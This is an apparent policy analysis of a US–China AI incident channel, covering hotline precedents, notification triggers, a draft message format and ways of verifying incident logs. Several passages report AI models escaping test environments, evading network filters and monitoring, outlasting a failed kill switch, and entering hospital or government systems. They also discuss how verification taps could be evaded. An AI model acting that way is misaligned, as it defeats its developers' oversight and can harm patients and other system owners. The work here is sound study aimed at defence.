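The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 is the oldest safety arrangement between the American and Chinese armed forces. It commits officers to meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air but provides no emergency line.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese airbase with its crew of 24. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador and a retired admiral, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who would not take his calls. China released the crew after 11 days, when Prueher gave the foreign minister a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Diplomats ended the crisis, although on the first day China's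 diplomats had been as hard to reach as its military officers. Officers did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

In February 2008, the US and China agreed to set up a Defense Telephone Link between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry. In practice, one side requests a call, and the call connects only if the other accepts. In 2015, the two countries added a procedure for using the link to send notifications in a military crisis.

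Direct military contact has been useful at least once. In late 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, later told Congress that he had called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that no attack was coming. Critics accused Milley of going behind Trump's back, but he said he had coordinated the calls with the defence secretary's staff. An officer may take a warning from another officer very seriously, but both governments need to know beforehand who has authorised it.

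After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings under the 1998 agreement. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing also suspended the military hotline, agreed in November 2023 to restore it and has used it little since.

The balloon crisis fell between those dates. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had used force and so failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Diplomats from both countries had been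 discussing the balloon before the shootdown, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks after it.

In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said that hotlines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms. One explanation is that Chinese officials won't speak until their leaders have agreed on a position. Another is that Beijing doubts the value of making military encounters safer. Chinese officers have long argued that American patrols near China's coast cause the danger, so a reliable emergency line might only encourage more patrols. This concern applies less to AI accidents, since a runaway agent from either country could damage both.

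The military lines are busier now. Global Times reports that the 1998 agreement's working group met in Hawaii in May 2026 as well as in Shanghai in November. The crisis communication working group held its fourth meeting that month, in Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Cynthia Carras, a civilian Pentagon official, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's office for foreign contacts. The two sides discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Neither official commands forces, and neither side mentions AI in its public account.

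### Bessent and He

The economic track produced the AI channel. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on AI chips out of it. Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. By 26 September, both governments had announced the agreement. The economic track probably moved this quickly because Bessent and He each have direct access to their leader, and few diplomatic or military working groups could have matched its speed.

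Bessent's authority also extends beyond economics when Trump wants it to. On 20 November he, rather than the secretary of war, told CNBC about the leaders' pledge on military AI. But he announced a decision Trump and Xi had already made, and neither he nor his Chinese counterpart commands any forces.

The main weakness of this design is that the same people also negotiate over trade. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Treasury and State had helped draft the latest measures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If Bessent had warned He that week about a dangerous Chinese model, He could reasonably have wondered whether the warning was an argument for more restrictions. The State Department would face some of the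 same suspicion, but a watch officer sending a standard form would probably face less than a trade negotiator making a call.

Economic talks also have their own crises. In April 2025, the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent, and Bessent and He did not meet for talks until 10 May, in Geneva. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapsed, the officials running the AI channel would be involved in the dispute.

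### The four designs compared

| Design | Speed | Technical competence | Authority to commit the state | Survival in a crisis | Risk of capture by intelligence interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-ministry centre (NRRC) | High for messages in agreed formats | Strong on arms control, little on AI | Sends for other agencies but decides nothing | Stayed open through the war in Ukraine; China has no equivalent line with Washington | Fairly low, though agencies can withhold what they know |
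| Security and police line (2015 agreement) | Unknown, with no public emergency use | Highest, with investigators on both sides | Can open investigations and make arrests | Ministerial dialogue lapsed after 2017 | High, because the MSS and American intelligence agencies took part |
| Military line | High only if the other side picks up | Strong on weapons and sensors, weaker on commercial AI | Commanders control their own forces; China's defence ministry does not | Failed in 2022 and 2023, since restored | High, because each side protects what its sensors can detect |
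| Economic track (Bessent and He) | High for political decisions, unproven at night or for routine alerts | Low without help from other agencies | Direct access to both leaders | Depends on trade relations and two people | Fairly low, but trade interests could capture it |

A foreign-ministry centre looks like the best place to send and receive messages. It has the strongest record of staying open, and its staff have no investigation, weapons programme or tariff to protect. But that record comes from dealings with Moscow, and Beijing's silence in 2001 seems to have been its leaders' decision. If they decide not to speak, no American office can get an answer. The balloon crisis suggests that the choice of agency still matters, because China's defence minister refused to talk while the diplomats stayed in contact.

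The centre's technical weakness is easier to fix. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff, and suggested placing them in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. These staff could advise the foreign-ministry desks without taking over the line. The 2013 arrangement with Russia divided the work the same way, with technical teams exchanging data and the NRRCs handling formal inquiries.

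### Dividing the work

The table is this reference's synthesis of the four precedents, and neither government has proposed or accepted it. It assumes that the State Department's NRRC handles American messages and that China's foreign ministry sets up a matching 24-hour desk. Where a cell names two offices, the American one comes first.

| Step | Commercial accident | Suspected state operation | Military encounter |
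|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | The developer or the victim, which reports to CISA or the Cyberspace Administration | NSA and FBI, or the Ministries of State Security and Public Security | The forces on the scene |
| Decides | A duty officer at CISA or the Cyberspace Administration, using agreed criteria | The National Security Council, or the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission | The regional commander, or the Central Military Commission |
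| Sends | The NRRC, or the Chinese foreign ministry's desk | The same two desks, as a formal inquiry | The regional commanders by direct call, then the Defense Telephone Link, then the foreign-ministry desks if nobody answers |
| Receives a copy | Police, armed forces, Bessent's and He's offices | Armed forces, Bessent's and He's offices, and both leaders if vital systems are at risk | Foreign-ministry desks and both leaders' offices |
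| Follows up | CISA and CAISI, with China's national cyber emergency centre | The secretary of state and Wang Yi | Officers who meet under the 1998 maritime agreement |

Suppose an American company finds that one of its test agents has entered a hospital network in Guangzhou. The company calls CISA, whose duty officer checks the report against the agreed criteria and passes it to the NRRC. The NRRC sends a short warning, and the desk in Beijing forwards it to the Cyberspace Administration, the police and the Central Military Commission at the same time. The commission needs the warning because someone there may already be looking at traffic from an American address without knowing the cause, just as Russian radar crews in 1995 had not heard about the rocket.

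Intelligence agencies supply facts in a suspected state operation, but they do not decide alone whether to send the inquiry, which makes it harder for the NSA or the MSS to keep quiet to protect a source. The police agencies from the 2015 dialogue can join later if both governments accept that the culprits were criminals, but starting with them would risk putting the suspect in charge of the investigation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

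Bessent and He receive copies in the first two cases and continue to negotiate the channel's rules. They could also intervene if one side stopped answering. This arrangement would use their access to both leaders without making a trade negotiator responsible for an overnight warning.

The arrangement needs decisions neither government has made. CISA has no general power to make an American developer report an agent's escape, and China's foreign ministry would need technical staff from other agencies. The Chinese column of responsibilities is more speculative because Beijing publishes much less about how its ministries and Party bodies work together.

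The most serious objection is that sharing responsibility would slow the first message. Each office that handles a warning has a reason to ask for changes. CISA might want more facts, the NSA might want to remove a detail, and Treasury might want to wait until a trade meeting is over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July finished within three days, so a warning that took a week to approve would arrive after a similar attack had ended.

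One office should decide whether to send a message, another should send it, and nobody else should be able to delay the first message. Agencies that receive copies should get them when the message goes out, too late to edit it, but they can contribute to a fuller second message. The NRRC already works much like this, because its agreed formats mean officials don't have to seek permission each time.

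That answer is convincing for commercial accidents, where a false alarm does little damage and a late one could harm patients. It is weaker for suspected state operations, because a formal inquiry comes close to an accusation, and a mistaken one could itself start a crisis. In those cases, a few hours of discussion at the National Security Council would often be worth the delay. The answer also depends on Beijing letting a duty officer act alone, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov give reason to doubt. The two governments could start with test messages every two hours, as Washington and Moscow do, to see whether the Chinese duty officer answers at night without first asking superiors.

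## When to notify and what to say

A duty officer who hears about a runaway agent needs a rule for deciding whether to tell the other country. The two governments have not published one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes China's State Council announcing "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", but neither the quoted passage nor the White House fact sheet defines an incident. Governments have written such rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and real emergencies have tested some of them.

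### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about events that could start a nuclear war by mistake. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each side must also notify the other immediately if its missile-warning system detects an unidentified object or shows signs of interference.

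The duty to notify therefore falls on the country that sees something strange as well as the country that caused it. An AI version of this rule would require Beijing to tell Washington about an unexplained intrusion from American IP addresses before treating it as an attack. In less dangerous cases, the 1971 agreement lets either side inform the other or ask for information. Urgent messages go over the leaders' hotline, but the agreement does not list what they must contain.

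A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout that morning. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention On Early Notification Of A Nuclear Accident* (1986). A state must give notice, even if no one abroad has been harmed yet, when an accident releases or will probably release radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety.

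The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as summarized by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, requires a state to report the nature, time and place of an accident "forthwith", then promptly send details such as the facility involved, the "assumed or established cause", the weather and any protective measures. The state need only send what it knows at the time, but it must keep the other countries updated and answer their questions. Each country must also have a contact point that is always available. The list of covered facilities leaves out nuclear weapons, but states may report other accidents if they wish.

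For disease outbreaks, the International Health Regulations give officials a test with four questions. WHO's *Reporting events*, from the World Health Organization, lists them:

- Could the event do serious damage to public health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Is it at significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Are limits on travel or trade a significant risk?

A country has 48 hours to assess an event. If it answers yes to at least two of the assessment questions, it must notify WHO within 24 hours. The flowchart in *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* requires notice of any case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of the answers. According to *IHR Brief 2*, a notification includes case definitions, laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and any measures the country has taken.

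The amended International Health Regulations, in a text from the Council of the European Union, still count the 24 hours for notifying WHO from when the country has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays every later step. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* partly avoids this delay by letting officials discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before a laboratory confirms it, though they need the health department's approval to notify WHO of a confirmed case of a listed disease.

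The rule's best-known test involved China. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require at least a first reply within 24 hours.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 US–Soviet agreement | An unexplained nuclear incident or warning-system alarm that could create a risk of war | Not specified | Immediately |
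| 1986 nuclear accident convention | A release of radioactive material that may affect another country's safety | Nature, time and place, then details as they become known | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations | Two of the four questions answered yes, or a disease on the fixed list | Case definitions, test results, cases, deaths and measures taken | 24 hours after an assessment that may take 48 hours |

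The health deadlines would be too slow for many AI incidents. Together they allow 72 hours, about as long as the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted. But a short list of events that always require notice would save an AI duty officer from judging the worst cases under pressure.

### Triggers suggested for AI

The analysts VOA interviewed were mostly predicting what the two governments would choose as a trigger for notification. Triolo thought it would likely be unauthorised access by an agent, and Chan thought it would likely be serious physical or economic harm. Sisson instead sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She sets no minimum level of harm, but the most serious cases would go to both leaders.

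Karson and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give a fuller definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which they published before the two governments agreed on the channel. They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Under their proposal, notification would be voluntary. The channel would cover risks both countries share, such as loss of control or the theft of a model by criminals, and would leave attacks clearly attributed to a state to other mechanisms.

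Another IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would have the two countries develop shared definitions and notification procedures, and review incidents together afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also favour a narrow technical agenda in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They would have the two countries discuss cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

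Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, are among the few who have tried a set of triggers on past cases. Their test has eight criteria and three possible results: escalate to international coordination, send an alert, or discard. Officials first check that AI helped cause the incident and that no exclusion applies, such as one for military use. Three events then lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed:

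- an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- someone takes a model's weights;
- the developer loses control of the system.

For everything else, officials ask whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it could spread across borders, whether the damage is permanent, and whether the incident was a near miss that could happen elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues applied the test to ten incidents and variants of them. Five led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no international response. The escalated cases included state-sponsored cyber-espionage, and those with no international response included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. An autonomous agent's "strategic misalignment" led only to an alert, even though the case came under loss of control. Officials would therefore need a precise definition of when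 a developer has lost control.

Chinese proposals mostly concern emergencies inside China. Karson and Koh note that the country's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests how frontier AI could fit into China's emergency preparedness and monitoring system. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and announce beforehand which results would require stronger security. Such a trigger would apply before any incident occurred, but a government might not want to use it internationally because each warning would reveal a new ability to a rival.

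### The triggers applied to three cases

The first column of results below concerns the Chinese data that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude. The second concerns an American agent that enters a Chinese portal, much as another agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. The third concerns an American company's test agent that accidentally shuts down a hospital in Guangzhou. The analysts have not assessed these cases, so the results are inferences from the analysts' wording.

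| Trigger | Relay of Chinese data | Entry into a government portal | Hospital outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | No, because a company forwarded the requests | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Only if serious harm follows | Yes |
| Sisson: accident or deliberate attack | Fits neither category well | Accident | Accident, for the leaders if the system is critical enough |
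| Karson and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Gomez and colleagues: eight criteria | Probably discard | Escalate if the developer lost control, otherwise perhaps an alert | Escalate |

The hospital case is easier to decide, but the analysts' triggers differ on the portal because an agent can enter a computer system without causing serious harm. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes the Australian site as a portal for Medicare statistics, where OpenAI's agents reached public and non-public files. Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have unless the files were very valuable.

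Triolo's trigger seems better for avoiding a crisis between rivals. Officials in Beijing who found an American AI agent in a ministry's files would not know that it had entered by accident during another task, and would probably suspect espionage. They could infer little about the motive from the amount of damage. But intelligence agencies might object, because both countries break into each other's systems on purpose. If Washington reliably reported every accidental intrusion, Beijing could conclude that any unreported one was deliberate.

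None of the five triggers clearly covers the relay, even though Bessent says it helped convince Beijing that the technology was powerful. No agent broke in anywhere, and nobody's life was in danger. The relay was also ongoing, so there was no obvious moment to send a warning. If Beijing wants to hear about cases like this, the two governments will need a separate trigger for large leaks of government or military data. Washington may resist one, because such leaks give it useful intelligence.

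The proposals also differ on attacks by states. Karson and Koh would exclude such attacks from the channel, while the espionage case met Gomez and colleagues' test for escalation. Karson and Koh's rule suits a channel between two governments, either of which could be behind an attack. But officials often cannot tell an accident from an attack in the first hours, and neither could the victims of the Hugging Face intrusion. The channel would have to accept messages about incidents of unknown cause, and officials would have to move them elsewhere once the evidence pointed to a state.

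### What to do with tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the channel, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources said models had bypassed guardrails, escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Some attempts failed, and most incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. By comparison, OpenAI had recently disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior", according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

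The total is high partly because the companies run many tests. Mills's sources put the number at hundreds of thousands of runs or more, and in some of them the testers try to make the model misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in one experiment, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Ordinary use should produce far fewer, but even a very low rate leads to many attempts over enough runs.

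The channel could not handle a notification for every incident. If the companies had found 20,000 incidents over 100 days, reporting all of them would have meant 200 messages a day from the American side alone. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged about six a day, and they had trained staff and agreed formats. Chinese officials could easily miss an important message, and the rest would give them a detailed list of weaknesses in American models.

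A narrower version of Triolo's trigger would remove most of these cases. A government would send a warning if an AI system had entered a computer in the other country without the owner's permission, or was likely to do so within hours. An escape attempt that stayed inside the laboratory would not require a warning. The governments could add a short list of events that always require one, like the list for smallpox. It would include interference with nuclear command, hospitals or power grids, and the theft of a leading model's weights.

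The two AI desks could exchange a monthly count of minor cross-border incidents, grouped by cause. This would reveal patterns that no single case shows and give the staff regular practice. Gomez and colleagues point to the European Union's rules for banks and other financial firms, which must add up related computer failures that have the same cause. The rules also set measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

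Loss of control is harder to turn into a rule. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until engineers stopped it. Gomez and colleagues' trigger could have required a warning because the developer's main safeguard did not work during those hours, while a trigger based on harm would not have required one.

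If the chatbot had been Chinese, whether Triolo's trigger required a notification would depend on whose permission counts. OpenAI had not allowed the model to go online, but the chatbot was open to the public. The computer owner's permission is the better standard for a warning, since the owner is the one who may think it is under attack.

### Why a government might stay silent

A good trigger is useless if the government concerned would rather say nothing. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that the rival misreads the event as an attack, L the loss if it does, q the chance that the rival believes the message, and C the cost of disclosure. A government that considers only its own interests gives notice if:

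q × p × L > C

With p = 0.2, L = 100 and C = 10, a message that the rival is certain to believe (q = 1) prevents an expected loss of 20. This is more than the 10 the government loses by sending it, so the message is worth sending. If q is 0.4, the message prevents an expected loss of 8, and the government does better to stay silent. It breaks even at q = 0.5.

C includes the embarrassment of admitting an accident and what the rival might learn about the model, its safeguards or the agency that detected the problem. A government can lower C by leaving out sensitive details. If a shorter message reduced C from 10 to 6, it would be worth sending even at q = 0.4, as long as omitting the details did not make it less believable. The government can also try to raise q with evidence the rival can check for itself.

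The formula doesn't count harm to the victims. Suppose the Guangzhou hospital's staff think they have an ordinary computer failure, so the chance that Beijing sees an attack is only 0.05. Even a fully believed message would then prevent an expected loss of just 5, and a selfish government would stay silent while patients were in danger. Karson and Koh argue that a voluntary channel is more achievable, and they are probably right about the politics, but its main weakness is that it gives each government the most freedom to keep quiet when its rival suspects nothing.

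A formal duty would help only if breaking it had consequences. The 1986 convention lets states take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but also lets them opt out of both. In practice, the fear of discovery may matter more. Suppose that if Washington hid an incident, there would be a 20 per cent chance of Beijing later finding out, which would do damage of 20. Giving notice then avoids a further 4 in expected damage. This brings the total in the q = 0.4 case to 12, which is more than the 10 lost by sending the message.

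The Chernobyl accident was almost certain to be discovered, because Sweden could measure the fallout. An AI agent may leave only log entries that resemble those from many other intrusions, so discovery is less likely and governments are under less pressure to be honest.

### A minimal first message

The first message should help the receiving country stop the damage and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't need to explain how the accident happened. The draft below takes the 1986 convention's principle of sending only what is known and applies it to the hospital in Guangzhou. Neither government has proposed these fields.

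| Field | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and contact | First message on this incident, with the duty officer's direct line | The receiver can ask questions at once |
| Type of incident | Accident. Other choices: misuse by a private group, suspected attack, unknown | Puts the message in front of the right officials |
| Times, in UTC | Began about 02:10, developer noticed at 04:30, government informed at 05:05 | The receiver can find the event in its own records |
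| Systems affected or at risk | Patient records at one hospital in Guangzhou, possibly others | Identifies who needs help first |
| What the AI system is doing | Logging in to staff accounts and changing files | Tells defenders what to look for |
| Status | Still active on two rented servers | Shows whether the danger is over |
| Network addresses | The addresses of both servers | The hospital can block them |
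| Action taken | Developer has shut down its own servers and asked the rental company to do the same | Avoids duplicated work |
| Certainty | Known: the agent came from a company's test. Assumed: nobody ordered the intrusion. Not known: whether it copied data | The sender can correct an assumption later without seeming to have lied |
| Permission to share | The hospital and its internet provider may see this message | The warning reaches the people who can act on it |
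| Next update | By 08:00, even if nothing has changed | Silence after 08:00 would signal a problem |

In the week after the Hugging Face attack, American officials could have written "not known" in the certainty field instead of passing on a denial. The sharing field adapts a provision of the 1986 convention that allows a country to use what it receives without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence. In an AI incident, too much confidentiality could prevent the hospital from receiving the addresses.

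The draft leaves out the model's name, the company's name and the method of escape, so the sender gives up little by disclosing the incident. Defenders in Guangzhou might still want the model's name to help them predict what the agent could do next. The sender should add it if the agent is still active and the two sides can't stop it quickly. Fuller reports could follow one of the templates that Karson and Koh recommend, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

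A realistic deadline for the first message would be a few hours after the national government learns of the incident. Under China's domestic rules, national officials can already learn of a major incident within five hours. The United States would be slower until developers had to report directly to the federal government. The Defense Telephone Link would be unsuitable as the main line for these messages because, according to Karson and Koh, a call on it requires 48 hours' notice.

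The victim's government could use almost the same form to ask a question. If Beijing noticed the intrusion first, it would fill in the times, the addresses and the systems affected, mark the type as unknown, and ask whether an American company was running a test. Washington could reply immediately that it did not yet know and say when it would write again.

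## How a government's account of an incident could be checked

Suppose Beijing has received the message about the hospital in Guangzhou, and a day later Washington adds that the agent has stopped. Chinese engineers can quickly compare the times and network addresses in Washington's account with the hospital's own logs. But they can't see what happened inside the American company, which much of the account describes.

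Washington's account contains five claims, and each needs different evidence. A Chinese notification to Washington would raise the same questions.

| Claim | In the Guangzhou case | Most useful evidence | What would remain unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log is complete | The company has produced a record of everything the agent did | Records fixed before the incident, compared with the hospital's logs | That nothing went unrecorded |
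| Which model acted | The company's test model chose the commands | A re-run of the model on the recorded inputs | Who was running it |
| For whom it acted | The company was running its own test | Account, payment and contract records | That no government gave a secret order |
| It was an accident | Nobody ordered the intrusion | Test plans, instructions and interviews | What people intended |
| It has stopped | No copy of the agent is still running | Checks on known servers, and quiet on the hospital's network | That no unknown copy exists |

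### Research on verifying AI treaties

Most research on checking such claims is about how rival states could verify limits on training and running very large models, rather than how to check an account of an incident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent ways, or "layers", of verifying such limits. RAND, an American research institute, released the study as a working paper, before formal peer review.

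The first three columns below summarise their findings. The last column is an inference about how each layer would work after an incident.

| Layer | How it works | State of development in July 2025 | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Limited versions exist, but robust ones may require new chips | Could identify the model if the operator had set this up beforehand |
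| Network taps | Devices log data moving between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Taps at the edge of a data centre could record what an agent sent |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked | Sensors and methods of analysis still need work | Very little |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness | Good if someone involved is willing to talk |
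| Interviews | Investigators question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness | Good if several people know what happened |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Already in use | Needs no cooperation, but is hard to show to others |

Baker and colleagues consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, but a runaway agent might need only a few chips for a few hours. Baker and colleagues think chip features and network taps might also work at that scale, but the other layers of verification probably would not. Few people need to know about a small operation, and its power use could fall within a sensor's margin of error.

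*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) discusses checking AI workloads by the electric current that chips draw, and cites recordings in which periods of training were hidden among ordinary use. Current may help tell training from use, but it is unlikely to reveal whether an agent was booking appointments or hacking into a hospital's computers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. It concludes that most methods need years of research, but that giving inspectors physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre now and install cameras to check that none leave, whereas chips that report their own location would probably first need better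 protection against tampering.

The same substitution would work for some incidents. An inspector at the American company could copy the agent's logs directly from its machines and check whether those machines were still running. This would need no new hardware, but the US government would have to let the inspector in before the logs expired.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) comes closer to the problem of incidents by examining how governments could oversee models in use. Ansari rates 20 methods and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but those ratings assume a cooperative company. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive.

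### Whether the log is complete

An agent's log should contain its instructions, everything the model wrote, each action it took and each reply it received. A company that learns of an incident could delete the embarrassing parts before handing the log over. To show that it made no later changes, the company can commit to the log in advance with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code alone.

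The procedure has five steps:

1. The company records each exchange as it happens.
2. Within seconds, it computes a hash of the record and sends the hash to the other government or to a body that both governments accept.
3. The recipient stores the hash with the time of arrival, without learning what the record contains.
4. After an incident, investigators choose which records they want to examine.
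5. The company opens those records, and the investigators compute the hashes again. If they match, the company has not changed the records since it sent the hashes.

This prevents later editing, but a company could still leave something out in the first step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device, rather than the company, would hash all the traffic in both directions.

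Each side would need to be sure the other had not rigged the device. The design uses passive splitters, simple optical parts that divide the light in a fibre so that both sides receive a copy. The company can confirm that only hashes reach the foreign verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the company has not altered them. The company stores the original data. If the verifier challenges a hash, a separate secure facility checks whether the data complies with the rules and reports the result without showing the verifier the contents.

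Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but still need to test it in practice. They expect a few engineers could build a demonstration device in several months with fairly cheap parts. The design depends on the taps covering every connection out of the building, so one hidden radio link would defeat it. Even on a monitored cable, an operator could hide some information inside permitted traffic.

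Network taps carry over to interactions better than most treaty methods do, because traffic to a foreign system has to leave the data centre. If the agent attacked Guangzhou from the company's own site, its commands would pass through the tap. If it had moved to two rented servers, the tap would record the traffic that set them up but miss anything those servers then did on their own.

Storing all this data also creates a privacy problem. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping it for only a few days, letting large customers store their own records, or having the verifier choose a small sample of hashes so that the company can delete everything else. These options suit routine checks of large data centres but would work badly for an incident like the one in Australia, which the government heard about only after 84 days. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by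 default and lets some customers opt out of storage. If a customer's agent had caused the Australian incident, the most useful records might have been gone by then.

### What random checks can find

Investigators could not read millions of exchanges, so they might check a random sample. Suppose they check a share f of the logged exchanges, and the log contains k forbidden ones. Each forbidden exchange has a chance of 1 − f of escaping the check. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is:

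1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The table shows how quickly it falls as forbidden exchanges become rarer.

| Forbidden exchanges in the log | Chance of finding one if investigators check 1% | Chance if they check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0, because the log omits them | 0% | 0% |

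The last row does not depend on the sample size. If 300 forbidden exchanges leave through a cable that nobody monitors, the log contains none of them, so the formula gives 1 − (1 − f)^0 = 0 and even checking the whole log would find nothing. If only half of the 300 are missing from the log, checking 1 per cent of it still has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the others.

Random checks are good at finding large patterns. Checking a random 1 per cent of a complete log would have turned up about 3,000 of the requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude in ten days, but would almost certainly miss a single command that shut down a hospital.

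After an incident, investigators can do better than a random sample, because the hospital knows roughly when the intrusion happened and which addresses it came from. They can ask for every record from those hours and look for commands that reached the hospital but are missing from the company's log. A single missing command would show that the log is incomplete. This comparison needs no special hardware, but Washington would also want evidence that nobody in China had altered the hospital's log.

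### Which model acted

The simplest evidence would be an agent identifier, a label that names the agent and its operator. Anyone can copy a label, so the operator would add a digital signature:

1. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. Its software uses the secret key to sign each message that the agent sends.
3. The recipient checks the signature with the published key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

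Some of this technology is already in use. Ansari reports that Anthropic signs records of Claude's reasoning, and that Google signs similar records and some of its models' requests to outside tools. These signatures let each company check its own records, but an outsider such as the hospital cannot use them as independent proof of where a command came from. Ansari rates the existing version as ready to deploy, while a second reviewer gave a rating one step more cautious.

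Signatures would work well when an American buyer's agent and a Chinese vendor's agent deal with each other openly, because each could refuse unsigned messages. They would help much less with an intrusion, because an agent that logs in with a stolen password has no reason to identify itself, and the hospital's computers don't require an agent's signature.

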